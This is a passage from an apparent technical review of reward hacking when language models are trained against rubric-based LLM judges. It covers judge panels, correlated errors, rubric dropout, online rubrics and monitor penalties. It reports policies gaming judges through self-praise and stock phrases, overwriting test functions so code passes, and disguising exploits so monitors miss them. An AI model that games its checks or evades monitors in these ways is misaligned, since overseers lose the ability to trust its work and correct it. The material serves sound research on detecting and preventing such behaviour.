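Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a pass/fail judge, this is the second score that Lyu and colleagues tried. In CHERRL, the reward difference combines the bonus with any rubric points gained or lost because of other features that usually appear with the feature.

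The formula also suggests that production rates explain more of the CHERRL results than the odds ratios do. In the invented example above, 38% of self-praising answers are good, against 54% of the others. If the rubric score differs by a similar amount, about 0.15, the 0.5 bonus gives self-praise a net advantage of 0.35, whereas a feature unrelated to quality gets the full 0.5. Those advantages differ by a factor of less than 1.5, but onset varied sevenfold. The variation was even wider in Prime Intellect's forest stories, where only the rewarded word changed. "Forgotten" took 11 steps to reach half of the stories, and "Tuesday" took more than 100.

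An earlier study, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), used much the same calculation. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that the earlier study found the damage from a planted error in arithmetic tasks followed the error's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. Wrongly accepting answers that contained "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while a policy did not learn to exploit an error that gave a reward only half the time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* lists rubric rewards among the areas that still need testing.

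### What an audit of a rubric task would have to measure

None of these experiments tests such a prediction on a real rubric judge with naturally occurring faults, but they do indicate what a developer would have to measure.

The estimate first requires a list of candidate features, which is harder to draw up than a list of empty strings. Some come from attacks on the rubric. Others should come from reading the untrained policy's highest-scoring answers, since GRPO will reinforce those first.

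The developer then needs each feature's frequency and its average effect on the reward. Suppose 3% of answers claim to cover every point, and these score 0.08 above the overall average when the standard deviation is 0.10. The pull is 0.03 × 0.8, or 0.024. If 20% of answers have extra headings and score 0.01 above average, the pull is 0.20 × 0.1, or 0.020. The headings therefore deserve almost as much attention as the claims of full coverage, even though they look trivial to anyone testing the judge.

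Answers with more headings may score higher simply because they are better, so a higher score alone doesn't show that headings are a loophole. The developer can test this by editing answers and regrading them, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did, and asking a human reader whether the edits improved the answers. This shows whether the judge rewards the feature itself. The developer still needs the raw difference in reward between answers with and without the feature, because that predicts whether the feature will spread.

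The rate at which the policy uses a loophole and the rate at which the judge wrongly credits it should be measured on the same kinds of prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are medical, the policy adds a stock disclaimer to 8% of medical answers and no others, and the judge wrongly credits the disclaimer 60% of the time on medical prompts and never on others. Multiplying the overall averages, 4% and 30%, gives 1.2%, but 2.4% of responses earn undeserved credit because the policy adds the disclaimer only to medical answers, where the judge wrongly credits it.

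The number of prompts that reward the same feature also matters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny two-layer model on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. When few problems accepted a particular wrong answer, the problems that rejected it usually pushed the shared model away from it, but no such correction occurred when every problem accepted it. They then compared two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors. The model reached 98.7% accuracy when the checker stopped accepting the one wrong answer shared by every problem, and 90.9% when it stopped accepting the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. This setup is much simpler than training with a rubric judge, but the result favors fixing a generic criterion such as "well-organized" before an odd loophole in one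 prompt's rubric.

Rare features will remain hard to measure. To estimate how often a coding model would cheat, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* started the model's reasoning with text that led towards cheating, then corrected for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were about 300 to 100,000 times too low. Most of the early exploits contained no reasoning about cheating, so the method was sampling the wrong kind of exploit. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level, although this was shown only on an easy test.

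The developer should repeat the measurements on saved copies of the policy during training, because early measurements can miss rare features and a second exploit can overtake the first. The most useful comparison is between a feature's reward and the policy's current average reward, which changes as the policy changes.

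## What several judges can and cannot correct

When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit a policy found, the policy moved on to another after only 10 or 20 training steps. A panel of judges could stop many exploits at once, including ones nobody has listed, because a response would have to fool several models to earn the full reward. A panel can't correct a gap in the rubric, because every accurate judge will reward responses that exploit it. It can correct judge errors only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

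### The case for a panel

If three judges each accept 20% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will accept a given bad answer 10.4% of the time, and all three will accept it 0.8% of the time. Requiring all three to accept an answer before it is rewarded therefore cuts the share of bad answers rewarded by a factor of 25 compared with using one judge.

Some exploits depend on flaws specific to one model. Bukharin and colleagues found a different flaw in each of the three reward models they attacked. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments of its maths answers. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B accepted 91% of the wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B, judging the same answers, accepted only 57%.

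Researchers first tried panels of reward models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, summarize two early studies. Coste and colleagues found that combining reward models cautiously, such as by using the lowest score, could substantially reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models pretrained separately made a better panel than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Even those panels didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members shared some failures.

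### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab start with the variance of the panel's average error. Suppose each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The variance of the summed errors consists of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average:

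v = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

For independent judges, this would be σ²/J. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.6, five judges have an effective size of 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.67.

Several groups have measured these correlations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether judges could tell how two sentences are logically related, using items that 100 people had labelled. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of responses in which the better one was known. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check labels for online shopping data.

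| Panel | Average correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from 7 model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 small open-weight models, each with 2 prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading and 5 small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

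Using judges from different developers doesn't reliably make their errors independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between models from different developers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a small one gave a correlation of only 0.07.

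A panel with a larger effective size isn't necessarily more accurate, because effective size compares the panel with its own average member. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a majority of the three leading models chose the better response in 93.3% of pairs, while a majority of the ten small judges did so in 60.3%, with ties counted as wrong. A panel of six leading models scored 90.0%, and adding five small judges raised that to 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading models.

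A panel may not beat its best member. In Kohli's three tests, the panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. This comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because Kohli picked the best judge using the same items it was scored on. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did beat every individual judge.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seem. In Kohli's main test, when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since the correct label was whatever most of the 100 people chose, and those people often disagreed.

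### What search does to the remaining error

Training favors responses that the panel overrates, so even a small remaining error can matter. Afrin and Shihab study a simple form of this search, in which a model writes K candidates and the panel's average score picks the winner. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v · ln K)

This leaves out any amount by which the judges overrate every answer to the prompt equally, because that doesn't affect which candidate wins. With an error variance of 1 for each judge, the formula gives these limits:

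| Panel | v | Limit with 16 candidates | Limit with 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.94 | 2.75 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 2.58 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.49 |

A panel with an unlimited number of judges choosing among about 100 candidates has the same limit as a single judge choosing among 16. Searching more candidates can therefore cancel the entire benefit of adding correlated judges.

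These are upper limits, and the average overstatement in the researchers' simulations never exceeded 56% of them. The formula also assumes that the judges' errors stay about the same size while the search adapts to their scores. Afrin and Shihab warn that this may not hold when a policy is training, so a training run could exceed these limits.

They also tested real reward models. Two small language models wrote up to 32 answers per prompt, and a panel of four reward models from three families chose one. The panel had an effective size of about 1.5. Compared with a single reward model, it reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss from not choosing the best available answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Another reward model supplied the "true" quality, so these figures include its errors.

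A second test used maths problems with known answers. Averaging the scores of five reward models led to a correct choice on 10.0% of 120 problems. Using the lowest of the five scores instead gave 10.8%, and the best single model gave 7.5%, but these differences are too small to be reliable. The panel did beat the average single model, by 2.8 percentage points. All these percentages are low because only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct.

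### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

Developers can't catch a panel's shared errors by looking for disagreement, because shared errors don't cause any. Suppose three judges give an answer about the camping stove 8, 9 and 7 out of 10. If the answer deserves an 8, their errors are 0, +1 and −1. If it is dangerous and deserves a 2, their errors are +6, +7 and +5. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases.

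Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based only on the judges' scores can reveal the error that the judges share, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Disagreement measures the part of the error that differs between judges, which averaging reduces anyway. Discarding the prompts on which judges disagree might therefore remove the less dangerous errors and keep the shared ones.

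Judges can share errors, such as a preference for long answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges by adding harmless padding to responses. On one measure, bias towards the padding was 0.55 for a small Qwen model and still about 0.13 for stronger MiniMax models. If every judge on a panel has this bias, averaging their scores preserves it.

Finding a shared error takes outside evidence, such as a known answer, a program or an expert. A stronger judge is a less reliable check, because it may make the same mistake as the panel, which then stays hidden, or make unrelated mistakes, which look like an error that the whole panel shares. Two outside checks with independent errors would solve the second problem, but they are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models as checks, and the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and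 −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a judge.

### Training against a panel

A panel's performance on a fixed set of responses doesn't show how well it will perform in training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths. They asked an evaluator model whether each answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the policy evaluated itself, accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and assert that no other answer was logical.

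They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Averaging log-probabilities gives a confident "No" a lot of influence, and the reward did become smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

A small amount of outside evidence worked better. In the self-evaluation set-up, Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answers to some training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly at 1%. They didn't try combining known answers with the panel.

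Zhou tested a stricter panel, in which a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model all had to accept an answer. The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered maths questions with its thinking mode switched off, giving only a final answer and a trace of its working. About 20% of its answers were correct. Training used preference pairs instead of GRPO. The share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

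Zhou's explanation is that a judge that isn't given the correct answer responds to how plausible the submitted answer looks. If greater plausibility makes every judge more likely to accept, it also makes a majority or unanimous vote to accept more likely. Zhou proves this for any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection.

Zhou also had the three judges regrade answers from a policy trained on its own judgments. They unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers. At the rates at which each judge accepted wrong answers, about 497 would have been accepted unanimously even if the judges' errors were independent, so correlation between judges was only a small part of the problem. Training had mostly made the policy's wrong answers more likely to fool each judge individually. A low correlation measured before training therefore doesn't guarantee that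 a panel will stay reliable.

Changing what the judge did worked much better than adding judges. Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate was 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. A judge that writes its own answer first accepts a wrong one only if it independently makes the same mistake. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and a single answer to match, so it doesn't apply directly to most rubric tasks.

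### How twelve verdicts removed a category

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show how a panel can pass a shared error on to a policy. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

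At their normal settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly learned to abstain. The researchers therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. When Qwen3.5-9B judged Llama's answers, this threshold was a 98% probability of being correct.

Among its 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those answers. After 120 training steps, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could previously name, but only 1% of present-day capitals. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

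To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, they copied another judge's rejections on the training questions and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The policies then refused these shares of the former-state capitals they had known:

| Training answers rejected | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

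The effect didn't require a very strict judge. With a judge that accepted about as many answers as the real answer key, Llama refused to name 5% of these capitals when the judge accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them.

A majority vote of five judges, also set to accept 35% of answers, didn't help. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the policies lost 85% of the category in Qwen and 95% in Llama. Policies trained with single judges at the same setting lost 53% to 82% in Qwen and 89% to 98% in Llama. The judges came from different developers but rejected many of the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer to a question from this dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

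The panel was still better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. The strict threshold was partly to blame, because a looser version would have rejected only two of the twelve answers for one policy and four for the other, though the researchers didn't train with it. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided the problem by itself, and policies trained with it never refused to name a capital they had known.

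The strict judges had mainly changed which questions the policies refused, so overall figures would not have revealed the loss. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections when they abstained equally often.

Most wrongly rewarded answers didn't spread in this way. A policy memorized a wrong answer to the question where it had earned the reward, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The form of an answer did spread, and when the reward favored long answers, policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. With one judge, Llama began answering in full sentences, which made a third of its previously wrong answers correct on one set of questions. A layout that all the judges on a panel favor could spread the same way, whether or not it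 improves the answers.

In this study, the judges' errors were rejections of correct answers. Saying "I don't know" was the policy's sensible response to the rewards it received, not an exploit of a loophole. The results are therefore evidence about shared errors, not about how well a panel resists exploits. They come from short factual questions, and Yue and Vance didn't establish whether the same happens in open-ended writing.

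### Choosing how to combine verdicts

A panel's rule for combining verdicts determines which mistakes the panel corrects. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. The table compares independent errors with a case in which half of each judge's errors are on answers that all three get wrong. In the second case, the correlation between judges' errors is about 0.45, similar to some of the measured correlations.

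| Rule | Bad answers accepted, independent | Good answers rejected, independent | Bad answers accepted, half shared | Good answers rejected, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| All must accept | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 19.2% |

When judges share errors, requiring unanimity loses most of its benefit but still rejects many good answers. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) found the same trade-off with real judges when it tested every committee of one to six from a pool of six. Unanimous committees of four or five rarely accepted wrong code, but they also rejected correct code more often.

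A rule between these two may work better if the judges are too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 judges that seldom recognized invalid answers. The worst single judge had a largest error of 17.6% across six generators. Requiring eight votes reduced this only to 14.8%, while rejecting an answer whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. With strict judges, such a veto could reject too many correct answers. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of seven mostly strict judges rejected 7.5% of correct code when the vote was clear and 33.7% when it was close.

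False rejections can also cause training to reinforce an exploit more strongly. When a strict panel rejects most honest answers, an exploit that still passes gets a larger advantage in GRPO, as happened on the hard problems in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

For numerical scores, the developer can average the judges' scores or take the lowest. If an answer fools one of three judges into adding three points, averaging reduces the undeserved gain to one point. But if the other answers in a GRPO group are tied, a lead of one point produces the same advantage as a lead of three. Taking the lowest score removes the gain as long as at least one judge isn't fooled, but it also lets one judge's mistake lower the score of a good answer.

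The panel can vote on each criterion in a rubric, but it should use different voting rules for rewards and penalties. Requiring all the judges to agree makes it harder to earn points for patch testing. The same requirement would make the penalty for a criterion such as "Recommends applying heat" easier to avoid, because one judge that missed the advice could cancel it. For serious faults, a single judge's objection may be enough to apply the penalty, though this will also penalize more good answers.

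Three judges also triple the cost of grading if each grades every response, but some rules for combining their verdicts need fewer calls. If acceptance must be unanimous, grading can stop at the first rejection, and if a majority of three decides, it can stop once two judges agree. Averaging needs every score. Taking the lowest score does too, unless a judge has already given the minimum possible score. Before using a panel, a developer should compare it with one stronger judge of similar cost on responses that people have labelled.

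## Changing the reward while training runs

A panel changes who grades the responses, but the policy still trains against the same criteria at every step. Developers can also change the reward during the run by varying which criteria count, writing new criteria as new behavior appears, or penalizing responses that look like exploits.

### Why a fixed rubric gets easier to exploit

GRPO learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt. Early in training, many of those differences reflect real differences in quality. Once every answer about the camping stove mentions carbon monoxide, for example, more of the remaining differences may come from tricks that the judge wrongly credits. The rubric's writer also couldn't have written criteria against habits the policy hadn't developed yet.

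In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues tracked this process while training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics that averaged about 30 criteria. Between steps 400 and 600, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the policy 98.0% of the available reward on its training prompts.

Every 20 steps, the researchers also had the policy answer 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reference judge that costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the answers against the physicians' criteria. Both scores rose at first, but the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the reference score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 21.5 points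 by step 600.

The reference judge can be wrong too, but if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, its curve would be lower and still rise. The curves can't rule out that its errors changed as the policy's style changed. The answers themselves, however, suggest a real decline. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

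### Dropping criteria at random

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every step:

reward = (sum of m·w·g over all criteria) ÷ (sum of m·w over all criteria)

Here m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. As before, w is the criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge finds it met. Each rubric keeps at least three criteria. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra calls and the developer can log the full score.

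The method is named after dropout, which switches off random units in a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized" gets no reward for the summary at training steps where the rubric omits that criterion.

All responses to a prompt must be graded on the same criteria. The table shows what happens to two earlier answers about the stove if one of the four criteria is missing. One answer is short and correct, and the other says the stove is safe with the tent door open.

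| Missing criterion (weight) | Correct answer | Open-door answer | Correct answer's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9/10 | 5/10 | +4 |
| Don't burn the stove in the tent (5) | 4/5 | 5/5 | −1 |
| Carbon monoxide (3) | 6/7 | 2/7 | +4 |
| Fire (1) | 9/9 | 4/9 | +5 |
| Another way to keep warm (1) | 8/9 | 4/9 | +4 |

If each response had its own random selection, two identical copies of the correct answer could score 4/5 and 9/9, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other. Using the same selection for the whole group avoids this and gives every response the same denominator, which cancels out when GRPO calculates the advantages.

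The correct answer's lead averages 3 points over the four selections, or three quarters of its lead under the full rubric. In general, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies the average lead by 1 − f. So before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout favors the same responses on average as the full rubric does. What it adds is noise. If each criterion drops out independently, the variance it adds to a response's lead over the group average is

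f(1 − f) · (sum of w²δ² over all criteria)

where δ is the difference between the response's verdict on a criterion and the group's average verdict. The noise is largest when a response is ahead because of one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows down tricks aimed at a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement, but they treat the idea as motivation and not as an established mechanism.

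The stove example shows a drawback of dropout. The open-door answer, which could kill the camper, normally loses because it fails the most important criterion, but training favors it when that criterion is dropped. The formula treats essential requirements the same as ones that invite tricks. Yang and colleagues mention exempting some criteria from dropout but didn't test this. The exemption still seems worth making for criteria that prevent serious harm.

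### Near-duplicate criteria

Dropping a criterion has little effect if another rewards the same thing. For example, one of the medical rubrics is for a question about the ages at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria concern the upper age limit. One requires the answer to say that the injury becomes much less common after age five, another requires an explanation of the decline, and the third requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit".

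If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Dropping exactly eight of the 16 criteria lowers this to 10%. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested *block dropout*, which treats near-duplicates as one unit, so all three are dropped together 50% of the time. Before training, a small language model converts each criterion's text into a list of numbers, and a script groups criteria whose numbers are similar enough. It also splits very large groups, because criteria on the same broad topic aren't necessarily duplicates.

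### What dropout achieved

These are the average scores from the reference judge between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised scores by up to 7.0 points in science and 3.0 in medicine. It hardly changed each policy's peak score, so it mainly slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the 8B policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. The 8B policy trained with dropout stayed ahead in extended runs of two full passes through the data.

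The full-rubric reward on the training prompts does not show this difference. For the 8B medical policy, it was 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with 50% dropout.

The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting once. The exception was Qwen3-4B in medicine with 50% dropout, where two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The 3.0-point gain comes from the first run, and the second did no better than training without dropout. The largest science gains are much larger than the 3.1-point difference between those runs, but each comes from a single run.

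Block dropout has the same problem. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs on Qwen3-4B in medicine. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

The researchers also tried other dropout rates on the 8B medical policy. Rates from 20% to 50% scored slightly above the baseline, while 60% scored 0.5 points below it, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. An alternative method, POW3R, gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. It scored 1.2 points below the baseline, possibly because those are the criteria the policy is just learning to exploit. These differences are within the spread of the repeated runs.

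Dropout can't make up for a criterion that the rubric lacks. If a rubric for the wool rug has no criterion about heat, no subset of its criteria will penalize the hot iron.

### Writing new criteria from new responses

*CARE* (2026) rewrites a criterion that contains a loophole and adds a constraint when the policy develops a bad habit that no criterion covers. To detect reward hacking, it compares the policy's response with an *anchor*, another response with a similar rubric score. If the policy's response is substantially worse than the anchor, the rubric fails to capture the difference in quality.

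Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, don't wait for a sign of hacking. Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for new criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy and a control model each write eight responses to a prompt.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns these into weighted criteria.
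3. Another model call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge grades the policy's responses on the original and new criteria together.

The control model is either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step. Under the instructions, each new criterion must reflect something in one of the two responses, and the criteria should separate helpful responses from ones that game the system.

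One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about acidic conditions gets the same score as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion that rewards the useful point or one that discourages the irrelevant fact.

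Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric has only some of them, then

size of the error in the update ≤ S · (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S measures how strongly a typical response changes the policy. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit on the error. The argument assumes that the new criterion really matters and has the right weight, so it doesn't cover the risk that o3-mini invents a bad one.

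To test the method, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The first three columns are win rates against another model's answers. The GPQA-Diamond figures are the accuracies of separate policies trained on rubrics that experts wrote for science and maths.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
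| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human-written plus OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Human-written plus OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by about 8 points over human-written criteria alone, but by only 2.4 to 3.5 points when adjusted for length. The fixed general criteria, which cost much less, raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.3 points. They came from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which added them to stop its policy from hacking the reward.

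Rezaei and colleagues reported gains in benchmark scores but didn't measure how often the policy exploited the rubric with and without the new criteria. The gains may have come mostly from more detailed criteria and not from catching exploits, because using the previous step's policy as the control worked about as well on the benchmarks as using the starting model. If the current policy praises itself in every answer and the starting model never does, comparing them should reveal the habit. Comparing the current policy with the previous step's will rarely reveal a habit that has already spread, because the two will have almost the same habits.

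Self-praise is one of the habits that motivated the method. Rezaei and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), which reported that it emerged during rubric training. A policy might write that its advice is the most relevant, and the judge would often give it credit for relevance. Self-praise is easy to spot, so comparing responses at every step uses more computation than it needs. Adding one criterion to every rubric, as in *AdvancedIF*, uses less, but that wouldn't work for the carbon dioxide answer, whose fault is specific to the prompt.

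Writing a whole rubric in advance is especially hard when the task involves searching the web, because the writer can't know everything the searches will find. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a web research assistant that must support every non-trivial claim with evidence it has retrieved.

### Penalizing what a monitor catches

A developer can also leave the rubric unchanged and add a *monitor*, a separate model that checks responses for signs of exploitation, so that flagged responses lose points. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs for each set-up.

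Their main task was coding, with a loophole that let the policy overwrite the function that runs the tests. They tried two kinds of monitor, an LLM (Qwen3-235B) and a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). With a simple penalty for flagged responses, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose an exploit earns H on average and an honest attempt earns A. The monitor flags a share d of exploits and a share e of honest attempts. If d is greater than e, honest work pays better only when the penalty P satisfies

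P > (H − A) ÷ (d − e)

In the coding task, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, so an exploit earned 3.5. The policy was solving about 35% of problems when hacking rose sharply, so an honest attempt that compiled earned about 1.55 on average, 1.95 less than an exploit. If the monitor flags 90% of exploits and 10% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 1.95/0.8, or about 2.4, for exploits to earn less than honest attempts. A penalty of 3 is enough. If the policy then learns to write exploits that the monitor flags only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 1.95/0.4, or about 4.9, so 3 is too small.

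GRPO can teach the policy to disguise exploits from the monitor. Suppose two responses in a group overwrite the tests, and one adds a comment that makes the exploit look like an ordinary example. If the monitor flags only the plain one, the other gets 3 points more and training reinforces the disguise. In the actual runs, 5% of exploits had a block of explanation after the code without a monitor, and 29% did with the LLM monitor. No single feature was closely linked to the monitor's mistakes, so the policy probably used a mixture of tricks.

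For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, which a policy can't learn to cause. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. A monitor's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a penalty. The tricks also worked on three other LLMs that had played no part in training. In three runs, their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, compared with 43% for the LLM monitor.

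### Making a penalty harder to evade

Four LLMs did about equally well as monitors in tests before training, but policies monitored by the strongest, GLM 5.1, ended up solving 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those monitored by Qwen3-235B. Having the monitor reason before its verdict improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

Small or rare penalties didn't stop the policy from hacking, and it didn't need to evade the monitor to do so. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but could dominate the reward. With the heaviest penalties, which were proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into writing only incorrect answers.

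Another option is to drop flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them, so the policy gets no signal that pushes it away from whatever the monitor detected. With probes, this stopped the policy from shifting its internal activations to avoid detection, although it still found exploits that the probe could never recognize. With LLM monitors, dropping responses had no advantage over penalizing them.

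Easier problems also reduced hacking, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. Without a monitor, every run on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two tasks that are closer to rubric training. In the first, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. To imitate a biased judge, the researchers gave a reward of 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. In the second, the policy wrote short biographies and could raise its score by adding false details.

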